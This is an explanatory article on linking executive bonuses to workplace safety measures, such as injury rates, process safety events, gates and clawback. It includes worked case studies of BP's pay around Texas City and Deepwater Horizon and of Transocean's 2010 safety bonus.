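# Tying executive pay to safety performance

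## How safety results enter an executive's pay

Safety-linked executive pay depends partly on how well a company protects its workers and the people who live or travel near its operations. It is most common in oil and gas, mining and electricity, where an error can kill. Safety is usually one of several measures in the formula for a senior executive's annual bonus. The formula is set by the compensation committee, the board members who decide what executives earn (British companies call it the remuneration committee). A US public company explains the formula to its shareholders in a proxy statement filed before the annual meeting. Most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from such filings.

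### The parts of an executive's pay

Executive pay at a large listed company has three main parts: a fixed salary, an annual bonus and a long-term award. The bonus is cash or shares for one year's results, and companies usually state it as a percentage of salary: a chief executive with a salary of $1 million and a target bonus of 150% gets a $1.5 million bonus if the company exactly meets every target. The long-term award consists of shares or options that the executive receives only after several years, often on condition that the company meets certain goals. Ovintiv, an oil and gas producer, says in *Sustainability-Linked Compensation* that its salaries attract and keep people, its bonuses direct them to near-term targets, and its share awards hold senior leaders to results over several years.

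The long-term award is often the largest of the three. According to KPMG's *Guide to directors' remuneration* (2026), the median chief executive in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies listed in London, has a salary of £971,000. The median ceiling is 200% of salary for the annual bonus and 350% for the usual kind of share award. American packages are bigger. Benedict and Sayo (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*, put median total pay for chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $17.5 million for fiscal 2025. Such totals are partly estimates, because companies value share awards on the day they grant them. The amount an executive eventually receives depends on later share prices and results, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

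### From an injury count to a payment

To put safety into a bonus, a committee needs a number. When the research firm GMI Ratings studied S&P 500 pay in 2014, the number that companies named most often was the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Incentivizing Safety*. A recordable case is a work-related death, or a work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid. The rate is:

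TRIR = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a TRIR of 0.5 means roughly one recordable case for every 200 workers. The formula doesn't weight cases by severity, so a cut that needs stitches counts the same as a death.

The committee then fixes three points on the scale. At the target, the executive earns the planned amount for the measure. The threshold is the worst result that still earns anything, and the maximum is the point beyond which a better result earns nothing more. The committee also gives the measure a weight, which is the share of the bonus that depends on it. The payment for safety follows by multiplication:

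safety payment = salary × target bonus (% of salary) × weight × payout (% of target)

Suppose the chief executive with the $1 million salary and the 150% target bonus runs an oil producer whose staff work 4 million hours a year, and that safety has a weight of 20%. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the scale is common.

| Recordable cases | TRIR | Payout on the safety measure | Safety payment |
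|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 0.65 or more | 0% | $0 |
| 12 (threshold) | 0.60 | 50% | $150,000 |
| 10 (target) | 0.50 | 100% | $300,000 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 150% | $450,000 |
| 8 or fewer (maximum) | 0.40 or less | 200% | $600,000 |

The payout changes linearly between the fixed points. At this company, the ninth injury costs the chief executive $150,000, and so does the thirteenth.

Bonus formulas tend to combine several measures. Compensation in Context, a newsletter on executive pay, used the oil refiner Marathon Petroleum as a typical example. According to the company's 2021 proxy statement, 20% of the bonus, or $480,000 of the chief executive's target, depended together on a safety index, the rate of process safety events (explained below), environmental incidents and greenhouse gas intensity.

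The difficulty of the target matters as much as the measure's weight, because an easy target makes the safety payout almost as certain as salary. Summers, Kuk and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continues*, compared payouts across measures for the consultancy WTW. In North American annual bonuses, environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures, which surveys usually take to include safety, paid out at 128% of target on average, compared with 109% for financial measures. The figures do not separate safety from other ESG measures, and part of the gap may come from measures that are less quantitative, since environmental goals, which are more often numerical, paid out less than social and governance goals. Still, investors had told WTW that they doubted the rigor of such targets, and the averages give that doubt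 some support.

The weight on its own can also mislead, since it describes a share of the bonus and the bonus is only one part of pay. The effective weight is the share of all target pay that depends on safety:

effective weight = (safety weight in bonus × target bonus + safety weight in long-term award × target long-term award) ÷ (salary + target bonus + target long-term award)

If the chief executive in the example also has a $5 million long-term award with no safety measure, the effective weight of safety is $300,000 out of $7.5 million, or 4%. American long-term awards seldom include a safety measure. Summers and colleagues found that only 10% of US and Canadian companies used ESG measures of any kind in their long-term awards, compared with 70% in Europe. It is harder to decide how large the weight should be, but economists have a theory of how to pay people who must divide their effort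 among several tasks.

### What companies count

TRIR is a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures the precautions meant to prevent harm, such as the share of maintenance on safety equipment that is overdue. WorldatWork, an association for pay professionals, also lists completed training, reports of hazards and near misses, and corrective actions closed after an inspection. It would keep injury counts for oversight and base bonuses only on precautions, because people whose bonus depends on a low count have a reason not to report injuries.

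Safety measures also differ in the kind of accident they cover. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common injuries such as falls and cuts. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as fires, explosions, and blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well). TRIR mostly measures personal safety. A refinery can run for years with corroded pipes and untested relief valves without any effect on its TRIR, as long as nobody gets hurt. A committee that wants the bonus to reflect process safety has to add a separate measure. Marathon Petroleum's committee added the rate of process safety events, which are unplanned releases of material such as flammable gas.

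The two distinctions are independent of each other, so a measure can fall into any of four boxes:

| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | Leaks, fires and explosions |
| Leading | Workers who have completed safety training | Overdue tests of relief valves |

*ASX 100 CEO remuneration frameworks more long term, financial, and tougher*, a survey of Australia's largest listed companies by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, reports that some have begun to shift from rates that cover all recordable injuries to rates that cover only serious injuries or those that cause lost working time. The narrower rates give less weight to minor injuries, such as a cut that needs stitches. They are also based on fewer cases, so they vary more by chance from year to year.

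The same measures often apply to employees well below executive level. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Mining and Metals Update Q1 2026* (2026) reports that in mining groups with several sites, each mine typically has its own scorecard for production, cost and safety, and the site results add up to the company scorecard that determines the executives' bonuses. The same injury may therefore affect both a mine manager's bonus and the chief executive's.

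### Gates, discretion and taking pay back

A weighted measure lets a good year for profit make up for a bad year for safety. Committees can limit this in several ways, such as with a modifier, which scales the whole bonus up or down according to the safety result. They can also use a gate, a condition the company must meet before it pays any of the bonus, or a stated part of it. Many Australian companies have a fatality gate, which cuts the safety part of the bonus to zero if a worker dies, whatever the injury rate, but doesn't affect the rest of the bonus.

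Discretion is the committee's power to pay more or less than the formula gives. Guerdon Associates' *It has been a bad year for fatalities* describes ten Australian companies that cut bonuses after deaths. Three used a gate alone, five used discretion, and two used a gate and then made a further discretionary cut. In Britain, Alvarez & Marsal's *Executive Director Remuneration in the FTSE 350* (2025) found that about 10% of companies in the index, which covers 350 large and mid-sized firms, had used discretion to adjust the annual bonus. Poor safety was a common reason for a cut, but those cuts were usually smaller than cuts made for other reasons. Deloitte's *FTSE 100 companies continue to increase executive pay opportunities* covers the 55 FTSE 100 companies that had reported by late March 2026. A fifth of them had reduced bonuses over matters such as health and safety, ESG or risk, and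 11% of those cases, or about one company, concerned deaths.

Malus and clawback apply after the bonus has been decided. Malus cancels pay that the company has promised but not yet delivered, and clawback recovers pay that the executive has already received. If a board learns in 2028 that managers left injuries out of the 2026 count, it can cancel the shares from the 2026 bonus that the executive is still waiting for (malus) and demand the cash part back (clawback). Malus depends on deferral because it applies only to undelivered pay. Alvarez & Marsal report that 95% of FTSE 350 companies defer part of the bonus, typically a third to a half of it for three years.

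American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since late 2023, but the trigger is a correction to the company's accounts, so an explosion would not set it off. The *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (Papineau and Riley, 2025) found that 83% of 200 large US companies went further than the rule requires, by adding other triggers or by covering more people or more kinds of pay. The survey's summary does not show how many of the added triggers concern safety.

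### How common the practice is, and why boards adopt it

Few surveys count safety measures separately, because most group them with other ESG measures. The most recent separate count, Pearl Meyer's *Emerging 2026 Incentive Design Trends in the Oil and Gas Sector* (2025), uses the filings of 84 US companies. It found a safety measure in the annual bonus at 61% of oilfield services firms, which drill and maintain wells for others, and at roughly 40% or more of the companies that own the wells. The share is much lower among large US companies in general. Meridian Compensation Partners' *ESG Incentive Practices at S&P 500 Companies* (2024) gives 22% for employee health and safety, but is inconsistent about whether that is a share of the whole index or only of the companies with some social measure. If it is the latter, the share of the whole index would be about 15%.

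The current evidence for utilities and mining is indirect. In the same Meridian study, 93% of S&P 500 utilities and 81% of materials companies, a sector that includes miners, had at least one ESG measure in executive pay. Utilities were the only sector in which most companies (57%) had one in the long-term award. In a study of 2025 filings for the business research group The Conference Board, *What Companies Reward*, Hodgson and Jones found that non-financial measures typically make up about 30% of the weighting in S&P 500 bonuses that combine financial and non-financial measures, and more than a third in energy and utilities. Safety accounts for part of that share, alongside environmental results and the reliability of supply. Safety also tends to have its own weight. In *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*, Tonello, Hodgson and Jones report that companies more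 often make health and safety a stand-alone measure, whereas diversity and emissions goals are more often grouped in a scorecard with other items.

Companies were tying executive pay to safety before ESG became popular. Vezér and Wennerström (2020), in *The state of pay*, examined 2,684 large companies around the world for Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies for investors. Only 232, about 9%, tied executive pay to any environmental or social measure, and 153 of those used a measure of workers' health and safety. Materials, energy and utility companies accounted for 117 of the 153. Among 48 companies in especially dangerous lines of work, those that tied pay to safety had a higher median rate of lost-time injuries, 0.19 per 200,000 hours against 0.09 for the rest. That may only mean that companies with more injuries are more likely to adopt such pay, and it would take a different kind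 of study to find out whether the pay then reduces harm. Safety measures also seem to be outlasting the popularity of ESG. Ghisolfi (2026), in *E&S Metrics in Executive Remuneration*, recorded the first fall since 2020 in the share of US companies with environmental or social measures in executive pay. Pearl Meyer found that oil and gas companies were dropping the ESG label and many of the goals under it but keeping safety.

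Boards give three reasons for tying executive pay to safety. The first is motivation: executives who stand to gain or lose money over safety will attend to it. The second is the signal it sends to everyone else. Borneman, Mazzoni and colleagues (2024) write in *2024 ESG + Incentives Report* that companies added ESG measures "to signal focus and accountability". GMI Ratings, quoted in EHS Today's *Majority of S&P 500 Firms Link Sustainability to CEO Compensation*, similarly says that utility boards use pay to emphasize to managers that employees' health and safety matter to performance. The third is outside pressure. Australian pension funds, through their joint body ACSI, expect boards to factor deaths into executive pay, according to AICD's *Spotlight on safety report highlights risks for boards*. California's wildfire law presses the state's large electric utilities to build executive pay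 around safety.

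## BP's safety bonuses before and after Deepwater Horizon

BP, the British oil company, had two of the worst American industrial accidents of recent decades. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing the worst oil spill in US history. Before each accident, BP's bonuses already depended partly on safety, and the injury rate had been improving. After each one, the company changed what it measured and how much bonus money depended on the result.

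### What the Texas City refinery paid for

The refinery exploded during the restart of a processing unit. Flammable vapor escaped, and an idling vehicle nearby probably ignited it. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the explosion for two years and interviewed 370 witnesses. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) details how BP measured and rewarded safety.

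BP's refining executives in London had to approve payouts from the refinery's bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan. Half of the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was a recordable injury rate that, according to the CSB, left out deaths. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and their deaths did not affect the safety part of the bonus.

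Managers also had performance contracts that affected their pay. These contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction, and typically less than 20% to health, safety and environmental measures. The safety measures covered deaths, lost-time injuries, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. A small team at the refinery tracked process safety through overdue corrective actions, equipment inspections and relief-valve tests, but neither the contracts nor the bonus plan included these measures.

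BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. Three of the company's process safety specialists, including the manager of process safety at Texas City, later published an article on the lessons. They wrote that counts such as days away from work are a poor indicator of process safety, and that the measures in performance contracts had reinforced a focus on short-term cost cutting. The CSB found that a number of BP's managers, including senior executives, knew little about those lessons.

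Texas City had the same gap between the two kinds of safety. An internal study in 2002 rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent but called the condition of its equipment one of its biggest problems, counting more than 80 leaks of oil, gas or similar material in 2000 and 2001. By then the refinery had been through a decade of cuts. After BP merged with the previous owner, Amoco, head office told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25%, and Texas City came close. The cuts included inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

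A second investigation tied those cuts more directly to managers' pay. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. BP had set it up at the CSB's urging. At least one senior manager told the panel that progress toward the 25% cut became a milestone in every refinery manager's performance contract. The panel also concluded that BP had made real progress on personal safety but had misread the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

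Neither investigation proves that the pay plan caused the explosion. The Baker panel asked whether refinery managers had requested too little money because they expected a reward for meeting aggressive cost targets, but it couldn't tell, since most of the managers from 2000 to 2004 had left those jobs and the old budget records were limited. It also did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever knowingly withheld money from a safety project. CSB mentions one refinery head who considered the 25% cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, so managers did not always follow the incentives in their contracts. However, the plan paid five times as much for low costs as for safety, and none of the safety money depended on process safety.

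The panel asked for clear accountability for process safety at every level of management, and a combined set of leading and lagging indicators for the chief executive and the board to monitor. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records a similar request for BP to ensure that its senior executives use such indicators to strengthen safety at the refineries.

### Executive bonuses from 2005 to 2009

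The directors in London had a separate bonus plan. El-Sayed and Gwilliam (2012), in *BP Boardroom Compensation 2001*, followed it through ten years of annual reports. For 2005, half of the bonus depended on financial measures, 30% on milestones from the business plan and 20% on individual performance. Safety was one of several topics covered by the milestones and had no weight of its own. The directors' bonuses for 2005, the year of the Texas City refinery explosion, totaled at least as much as their salaries.

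The compensation committee imposed the penalty a year later. The formula for 2006 produced a result close to target, but the committee halved the bonuses after reading internal and external reports on US operations and safety. El-Sayed and Gwilliam found that the committee normally raised pay when it used its discretion in this period, and they treat 2006 as the one clear exception.

BP's 2008 bonus plan, under Tony Hayward, who had become chief executive in 2007, gave safety its own weight. The target bonus was 120% of salary, of which 25 percentage points (about 21% of the bonus) depended on safety, as judged by the board's safety committee. The 2009 plan reduced safety's share to 15%, with another 15% for "people" (which included staff surveys) and 70% for financial and operating results. These weights applied to only half of the bonus for the heads of the two main divisions. The other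 half depended on their own division's results, which included some safety measures. The company-wide safety result therefore determined 7.5% of the bonus for Andy Inglis, whose division drilled BP's wells.

The 2009 results were good on nearly every measure. Bonuses averaged 170% of salary, above the committee's normal ceiling of 150%, and Hayward's was about 200%. On March 8, 2010, six weeks before the blowout, Process Engineering's *BP reward scheme misses the point* reported that the recordable injury rate had fallen from 0.48 in 2007 to 0.43 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2009. It argued that regulators deserved more credit for this than BP's management, partly for the measures they had introduced after Texas City.

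### Why the measures missed the blowout

The 15% for safety covered both numbers and progress on plans, so it was broader than the refinery's old measure. But an injury rate is a very poor guide to the risk of a blowout. BP's staff and contractors worked 423 million hours in 2010, according to its *Sustainability Review 2010*. Eleven deaths over that many hours add about 0.005 to the injury rate, which was 0.34 the previous year. The Deepwater Horizon explosion by itself would therefore hardly have changed a safety bonus based only on the injury rate.

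The rate rose sharply in 2010, to 0.61, but the explosion itself contributed little to the increase. BP attributed the rise to the spill response, in which thousands of people did work such as cleaning beaches and some were injured.

A count of leaks would not have been a much better measure. After Texas City, BP began to publish its number of "losses of primary containment", which are unplanned escapes of material from pipes, tanks or vessels. Investigators had asked for this kind of process safety measure. The count fell from 658 in 2008 to 537 in 2009. It fell another 22%, to 418, in 2010, the year of the worst spill in US history, because a one-barrel leak at a refinery counts the same as a blowout. Counts of small leaks can reveal poor maintenance at a refinery, but they reveal little about a single well still under construction, where safety depends on a few decisions about cement,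 pressure tests and emergency valves.

### Who lost pay in 2010

The committee abandoned the formula for the company-wide part of the 2010 bonus and paid nothing for that part. Hayward and Inglis, who both left the board that year, got no bonus, and neither did Bob Dudley, who took over as chief executive in October. The Independent's *BP bonuses for two directors despite US oil disaster* reports that Hayward and Inglis each received a year's salary under their contracts.

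Two directors received bonuses. Iain Conn, who ran refining and marketing, got £310,500, and Byron Grote, the finance chief, got $621,000. Both amounts came from the 30% of the bonus tied to a director's own division or function. The committee limited that part to its target level, so Conn received his £690,000 salary × 150% × 30%. The committee could defend the payments by noting that neither man ran the drilling business. But they also meant that a tenth or more of a director's pay package could still be paid in the worst year in the company's history, and the newspapers reported them that way.

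The long-term award for 2008 to 2010 paid nothing. BP's total return to shareholders (the change in the share price plus dividends) was the lowest among the large oil companies in its comparison group, and last place earned no shares. The committee could override the ranking if it thought the underlying business had done better, and it had used that power in each of the previous two years to release some shares. El-Sayed and Gwilliam report that this time it judged the underlying results to be quite strong but let the ranking stand because the accident was so serious.

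The committee could do little about the bonuses it had just awarded for 2009. BP had paid them entirely in cash, so the committee had no deferred shares from that year left to decide on when the well blew out.

In October 2010 Dudley told employees below the board by e-mail that their fourth-quarter bonuses would depend on safety alone. Censky reported in *BP to base bonuses on safety* that the first three quarters, which included the blowout, would still count on the usual operational, financial and safety measures. For three months, employees could not make up for a poor safety result with higher output. The rule was hard to keep for longer, because bonuses based only on safety give staff no incentive to drill. The executive plan for 2011 went back to a mix of four groups of measures: safety and operational risk, short-term results, long-term results and people.

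### Shares that depend on three years of safety

The most durable change was under way before the blowout. In the pay report for 2009, the committee proposed that from 2010 directors would defer a third of their annual bonus into shares for three years. They could choose to defer another third. BP would match the deferred shares one for one, and both the deferred and matching shares would depend on the company's safety and environmental performance over the three years. If that performance was poor, the committee could withhold some or all of the shares.

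The 2010 bonus was the first to go through the new system. Conn's deferred shares from that year, with the matching shares and dividends, paid him £242,000 at the end of the three years. Later sums were much larger. BP's *Directors' remuneration report* (2015) shows that Dudley deferred two-thirds of his 2011 bonus. The committee consulted the board's safety committee, found steady improvement and no significant incidents, and released the full amount, which paid Dudley $3.4 million.

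Texas City showed that cutting maintenance spending can raise profit at once while the damage appears later. A delay like this deals with that problem, but three years may be too short. Total maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and the explosion came in 2005. BP added some protection by requiring directors to hold the matching shares for another three years, which exposed them to the share price but not to a second safety test. The condition also depends on the committee's willingness to use it. The committee approved full payment after judging that nothing serious had gone wrong between 2012 and 2014. That judgment seems fair, so the payment doesn't show how the committee would have acted after another disaster.

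### Measures and results after the blowout

By 2014 safety had a 30% weight in the annual bonus, twice the 2009 figure, split equally among three measures. Two now covered process safety. They were the number of leaks and the number of "tier 1" events, the most serious category in the American Petroleum Institute's classification. The third was the recordable injury frequency, BP's name for TRIR. BP published the full scorecard after the year ended. Each measure earned points equal to its weight if the result was on target, and up to twice as many if it was excellent.

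| 2014 measure | Weight | Target | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks (losses of primary containment) | 10 | 3–10% improvement | 246 | 7.96 |
| Tier 1 process safety events | 10 | 3–10% improvement | 28 | 0 |
| Recordable injury frequency | 10 | 3–10% improvement | 0.307 | 6.07 |
| Operating cash flow | 16.33 | $30 billion | $32.8 billion | 32.67 |
| Underlying profit | 16.33 | $14.5 billion | $12.1 billion | 13.78 |
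| Corporate and functional costs | 16.33 | 7% cut | 9% cut | 28.26 |
| Refining and marketing profit per barrel | 7 | $6.40 | $4.40 | 4.77 |
| Major projects started | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10.50 |
| Unplanned production losses | 7 | 9% cut | 6% cut | 5.95 |
| Total | 100 | | | 110 |

The directors earned 14 points for safety against a planned 30, and 96 for the financial and operating measures against a planned 70, so their bonuses came out 10% above target. Dudley's was $3.01 million. The zero for tier 1 events reduced it by about $274,000 compared with an on-target result, while the extra points for cash flow added about $448,000. The plan had no safety gate, so a director could have earned 140 points with none for safety if every other measure had reached its maximum.

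The same safety results also counted towards the long-term award for 2012 to 2014, with a weight of 11.1%. Over those three years, leaks fell by 32%, tier 1 events by 62% and the injury frequency by 15%, and the safety part paid out in full. The 28 tier 1 events of 2014 earned nothing in the annual bonus but helped to earn the maximum in the long-term award, because the bonus required improvement within the year and the award measured it from 2011. For Dudley, the full safety score in the long-term award was worth about $1.2 million, roughly four times what he lost on the tier 1 count in the annual bonus. His $3.4 million of deferred shares depended on much the same safety record.

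Across the years, the place of safety in the annual bonus changed as follows.

| Bonus year | Who | Weight of safety | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Texas City refinery | 10% | Recordable injury rate, without deaths |
| 2005 | Executive directors | No separate weight | One of several topics that shared 30% |
| 2008 | Executive directors | 21% | The board safety committee's assessment |
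| 2009 | Executive directors | 15% | Numbers, including the injury rate, and progress on plans |
| 2011 | Executive directors | One of four groups of measures | Safety and operational risk, including the launch of a new safety department |
| 2014 and 2015 | Executive directors | 30% | Leaks, tier 1 events, injury frequency |

By 2014, BP could also cancel or recover most kinds of performance pay. The exception was the cash part of the annual bonus, which had no malus or clawback terms. The committee said it would propose some when it next renewed its pay policy.

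### The 2016 shareholder vote

For 2015 BP reported the largest loss in its history but still paid its directors the maximum annual bonus. Dudley's total pay rose by 20%. At the annual meeting in April 2016, about 60% of the proxy votes opposed the awards, as Smith reported in *BP Forced to Cut CEO Pay by 40% After Shareholders Get Mad* (2017). The vote was advisory, and BP paid the awards anyway.

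BP could pay the bonus despite the loss because the formula did not use the profit it reported to shareholders. Under the 2014 rules, the committee calculated financial results using the oil price and refining margins it had assumed when it set the targets, so a fall in the oil price didn't lower the score. The 2015 plan also kept "underlying" profit as one of its two largest financial measures. Underlying profit excludes charges that a company regards as outside its normal business, and BP excluded the costs of the 2010 spill on that basis. Those costs were the main reason for the 2015 loss, but they didn't reduce underlying profit.

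One argument for excluding the spill's cost from the bonus formula is that managers have less reason to care about what they can control if they can lose a bonus over a predecessor's accident or a fall in the oil price. Dudley wasn't chief executive in April 2010, and BP had said in its report for 2014 that pay should not depend on factors outside the directors' control. But the full cost of such a disaster takes years to emerge. If the formula excludes that cost and the executives who were in charge have left, it has almost no effect on anyone's pay.

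The committee gave way a year later, using its discretion to take $2.2 million off the amount that the formula allowed Dudley for 2016. His pay for the year was $11.6 million, 40% less than for 2015. That implies a 2015 figure of about $19.3 million, so the committee's discretion accounted for less than a third of the drop. BP then proposed a new policy for 2017 to 2019, lowering Dudley's maximum pay by $3.7 million and promising harder targets. Shareholders approved it in 2017.

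Smith attributes the revolt to excessive pay rather than safety concerns. It is still relevant to safety pay because the advisory vote, though it could not stop the 2015 award, was enough to change both the next year's pay and the policy.

### Did process safety improve?

By BP's own numbers, safety improved. Leaks fell from 418 in 2010 to 246 in 2014. Tier 1 events fell by 62%, which implies a drop from about 74 in 2011 to 28 in 2014, too large to be luck. Nothing on the scale of Texas City or Deepwater Horizon happened in those years, but this is weak evidence because such accidents are rare even at badly run companies. The Baker panel had warned in 2007 that a period without a process accident does not show that all is well and may breed complacency.

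The new bonus plan is much harder to credit for the drop in leaks. Leaks were already falling before the blowout, and at a faster rate. They fell by 36% from 2008 to 2010 and by 41% over the next four years. If the heavier weight on process safety had made a large difference, the decline would probably have sped up, but it slowed. The slowdown isn't decisive, though, because the easiest leaks to prevent may have been eliminated first.

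BP also became a smaller company. It started to sell $30 billion of assets to pay for the spill, and it decided to sell two of its five American refineries, including Texas City. The scorecard shows leaks and tier 1 events as plain counts, so selling an old refinery also removes its leaks from the total. Injury frequency doesn't have this problem because it is a rate per hour worked. It improved much less, falling about 10% from 0.34 in 2009, the year before the disaster, to 0.307 in 2014.

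BP made other reforms at the same time as the new pay plan. It created a safety and operational risk department that was independent of the business divisions. The department's specialists worked inside the operations and could intervene in them. BP also replaced its chief executive and the head of its drilling business. The directors watched the risk more closely too. BP (2018) describes a board safety committee that received separate reports on wells, pipelines and explosions and visited sites to question staff. One member was Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program and served on the Baker panel. He joined the board in November 2010 and led the board's oversight of BP's compliance with its post-spill agreements with the US government.

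Any of these changes could have reduced leaks and fires even if bonuses had stayed the same, and they all reached the same managers within a few years of each other. To separate their effects, one would need a part of BP that got the new supervision but kept the old bonus, or the reverse, and no such part exists because the company made its changes everywhere at once. Besides, most of the rig's crew worked for other firms, mainly Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon and had its own safety bonus plan for executives.

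## Transocean's 2010 bonus and its "best year in safety"

Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, employed nine of the 11 people who died on the Deepwater Horizon. In a proxy statement filed on April 1, 2011, the company nevertheless called 2010 its best year ever for safety, and paid its top executives two-thirds of their target safety bonus. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies' disclosures to investors, asked the company to explain. Transocean eventually filed an amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*, with enough detail to reconstruct the bonus calculation step by step.

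### The formula and the override

Safety had a weight of 25% in the 2010 bonus, split equally between TRIR and an in-house measure called the total potential severity rate. The severity rate gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for an injury needing first aid to 30 for a death. Like TRIR, it was a total per 200,000 hours worked. Both measures had the same payout scale.

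| Result compared with target | Payout on the measure |
|---|---|
| 20% better | 200% |
| 10% better | 150% |
| On target | 100% |
| 10% worse | 75% |
| 20% worse | 50% |
| More than 20% worse | 0% |

The payout changed linearly between these points. The scale was lenient because a 10% improvement added 50 percentage points and a 10% deterioration took away only 25.

The TRIR was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, so that measure paid 95.2%. (A rate of exactly 0.74 would have paid 96.6%, so the unrounded figure was probably nearer 0.744.) The severity result was 35.4, about 7% better than the target of 38.0, so that measure paid 134.8%. The two payouts average 115%, so under the formula the executives had earned more than their target safety bonus in the year of the blowout.

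Steven Newman, who had become chief executive in March 2010, then recommended that the compensation committee use its discretion to set the TRIR half to zero. The committee agreed, citing the deaths, and left the severity half unchanged. Half of 134.8% is 67.4%, which newspapers reported as "two-thirds".

The rest of the bonus depended on cash flow value added (50%), the launch of a company-wide software system (15%) and the net cost of newly built rigs (10%). Cash flow value added is a measure of profit after a charge for the capital used. In the table, a point is 1% of the target bonus.

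| Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Points by formula | Points paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIR | 12.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 11.90 | 0 |
| Severity rate | 12.5 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 16.85 | 16.85 |
| Cash flow value added | 50 | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0 | 0 |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10 | $685 million | $792.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| Software launch | 15 | Three separate goals | All three beaten | 28.00 | 28.00 |
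| Total | 100 | | | 56.75 | 44.85 |

Transocean reported the total as 44.8%. Without the override it would have been about 57%.

The company's figures for the software measure don't agree. Staff training had 7 of the measure's 15 points of weight and paid 200%, which gives 14 points. The launch date had 4 and paid 150%, for 6 points, and system reliability had 4 and paid 200%, for 8. The total is 28 points, or 187% of the measure's weight. The amended report gives 173%, which would be only 26 points and would bring the whole bonus to 42.8%. The company paid 44.8%, so it must have used 28 points, and the 173% looks like a mistake.

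The software launch produced more than 60% of the bonus. Even if the committee had canceled the entire safety portion, the executives would have received 28% of target for software the company launched in April 2010, the month of the blowout.

### What nine deaths did to the score

Transocean's employees worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a TRIR of 0.74 means roughly 150 recordable cases, with each death counted as one case. The company's hours were about a tenth of BP's, so each death raised its rate more than it would have raised BP's, but nine deaths still added only about 0.045.

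The severity rate was supposed to correct for this, and partly did. A death scored ten times as much as an injury needing only medical treatment. The measure also covered near misses. For a dropped object, managers entered its weight and the height of the fall, so it could score heavily even if it hit nobody. But a single death accounted for 30 of the year's 7,133 points. The scale had no entry for an oil spill or the loss of a rig. It also left out incidents involving contractors' employees, so the two other men who died on the rig didn't count.

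Transocean almost certainly scored each death on the Deepwater Horizon separately, although the amended report is unclear about how an incident that kills several people is scored. The report assigns a value "to the incident", which could mean that the explosion scored 30 points in all. But in a letter to the SEC, Transocean (2011) disclosed that the rig had 383 severity points in 2010, over 113,032 hours of work. If the explosion scored only 30, the rig must have collected more than 350 points from other incidents by April 20. It is hard to see how, since the company's other rigs averaged about 52 points each for the full year. Nine deaths at 30 points each would make 270, leaving 113 for injuries and smaller incidents.

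On that assumption, it is possible to take the nine deaths out and run the formula again.

| | With the nine deaths | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| TRIR | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Payout on TRIR | 95.2% | about 121% |
| Severity rate | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Payout on severity | 134.8% | about 152% |
| Payout on safety as a whole | 115% | about 137% |

The deaths lowered the safety payout by about 22 percentage points, or 5.4% of the target bonus. Newman's target for the year was about $832,000, because he was promoted two months into it. Under the formula, the nine deaths reduced his bonus by roughly $45,000, or $5,000 each. If all other injuries had stayed the same, executives would still have received some money for the TRIR half until about 27 more employees had died.

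Including the Deepwater Horizon raised Transocean's severity rate only from 33.5 to 35.4, mainly because the rate was averaged over the whole fleet. The rig's own rate was 677.7, about 20 times that of the other rigs combined, but it accounted for less than 0.3% of the fleet's hours.

### Was it the best year?

Transocean's claim referred to these two measures, and for TRIR it was correct. The rate of 0.74 was the lowest in the figures the company sent to the SEC, which went back to 2000. But the improvement on 2009 was only about six fewer cases, which could easily be chance.

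The claim was weaker for severity. Transocean began tracking the severity rate in 2007, and its published rates for 2007 and 2008 (32.8 and 34.0) were both lower than the 2010 rate of 35.4. The company changed its method in 2009, when it stopped allowing for factors that made an incident less dangerous. It estimated that the 2008 rate would have been 43.5 under the new method, higher than the 2010 rate, but it gave no such estimate for 2007.

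The year 2010 tied with 2001 for the most deaths in the series. Deaths rose from none in 2007 to two in 2008, four in 2009 and nine in 2010, while TRIR improved every year. These figures show that TRIR revealed little about the risk of being killed on a Transocean rig. They are too small to establish a trend in deaths, and a large merger had added many rigs to the figures from 2008.

### Three years of discretion

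In each of the two previous years, the committee had cut bonuses because of deaths, and both cuts were harsher relative to the number of people killed.

| Year | TRIR | Employees killed | The committee's decision | Bonus paid (% of target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | Canceled the safety part | 87.4% on average |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | Canceled the whole bonus | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | Canceled half of the safety part | 44.8% |

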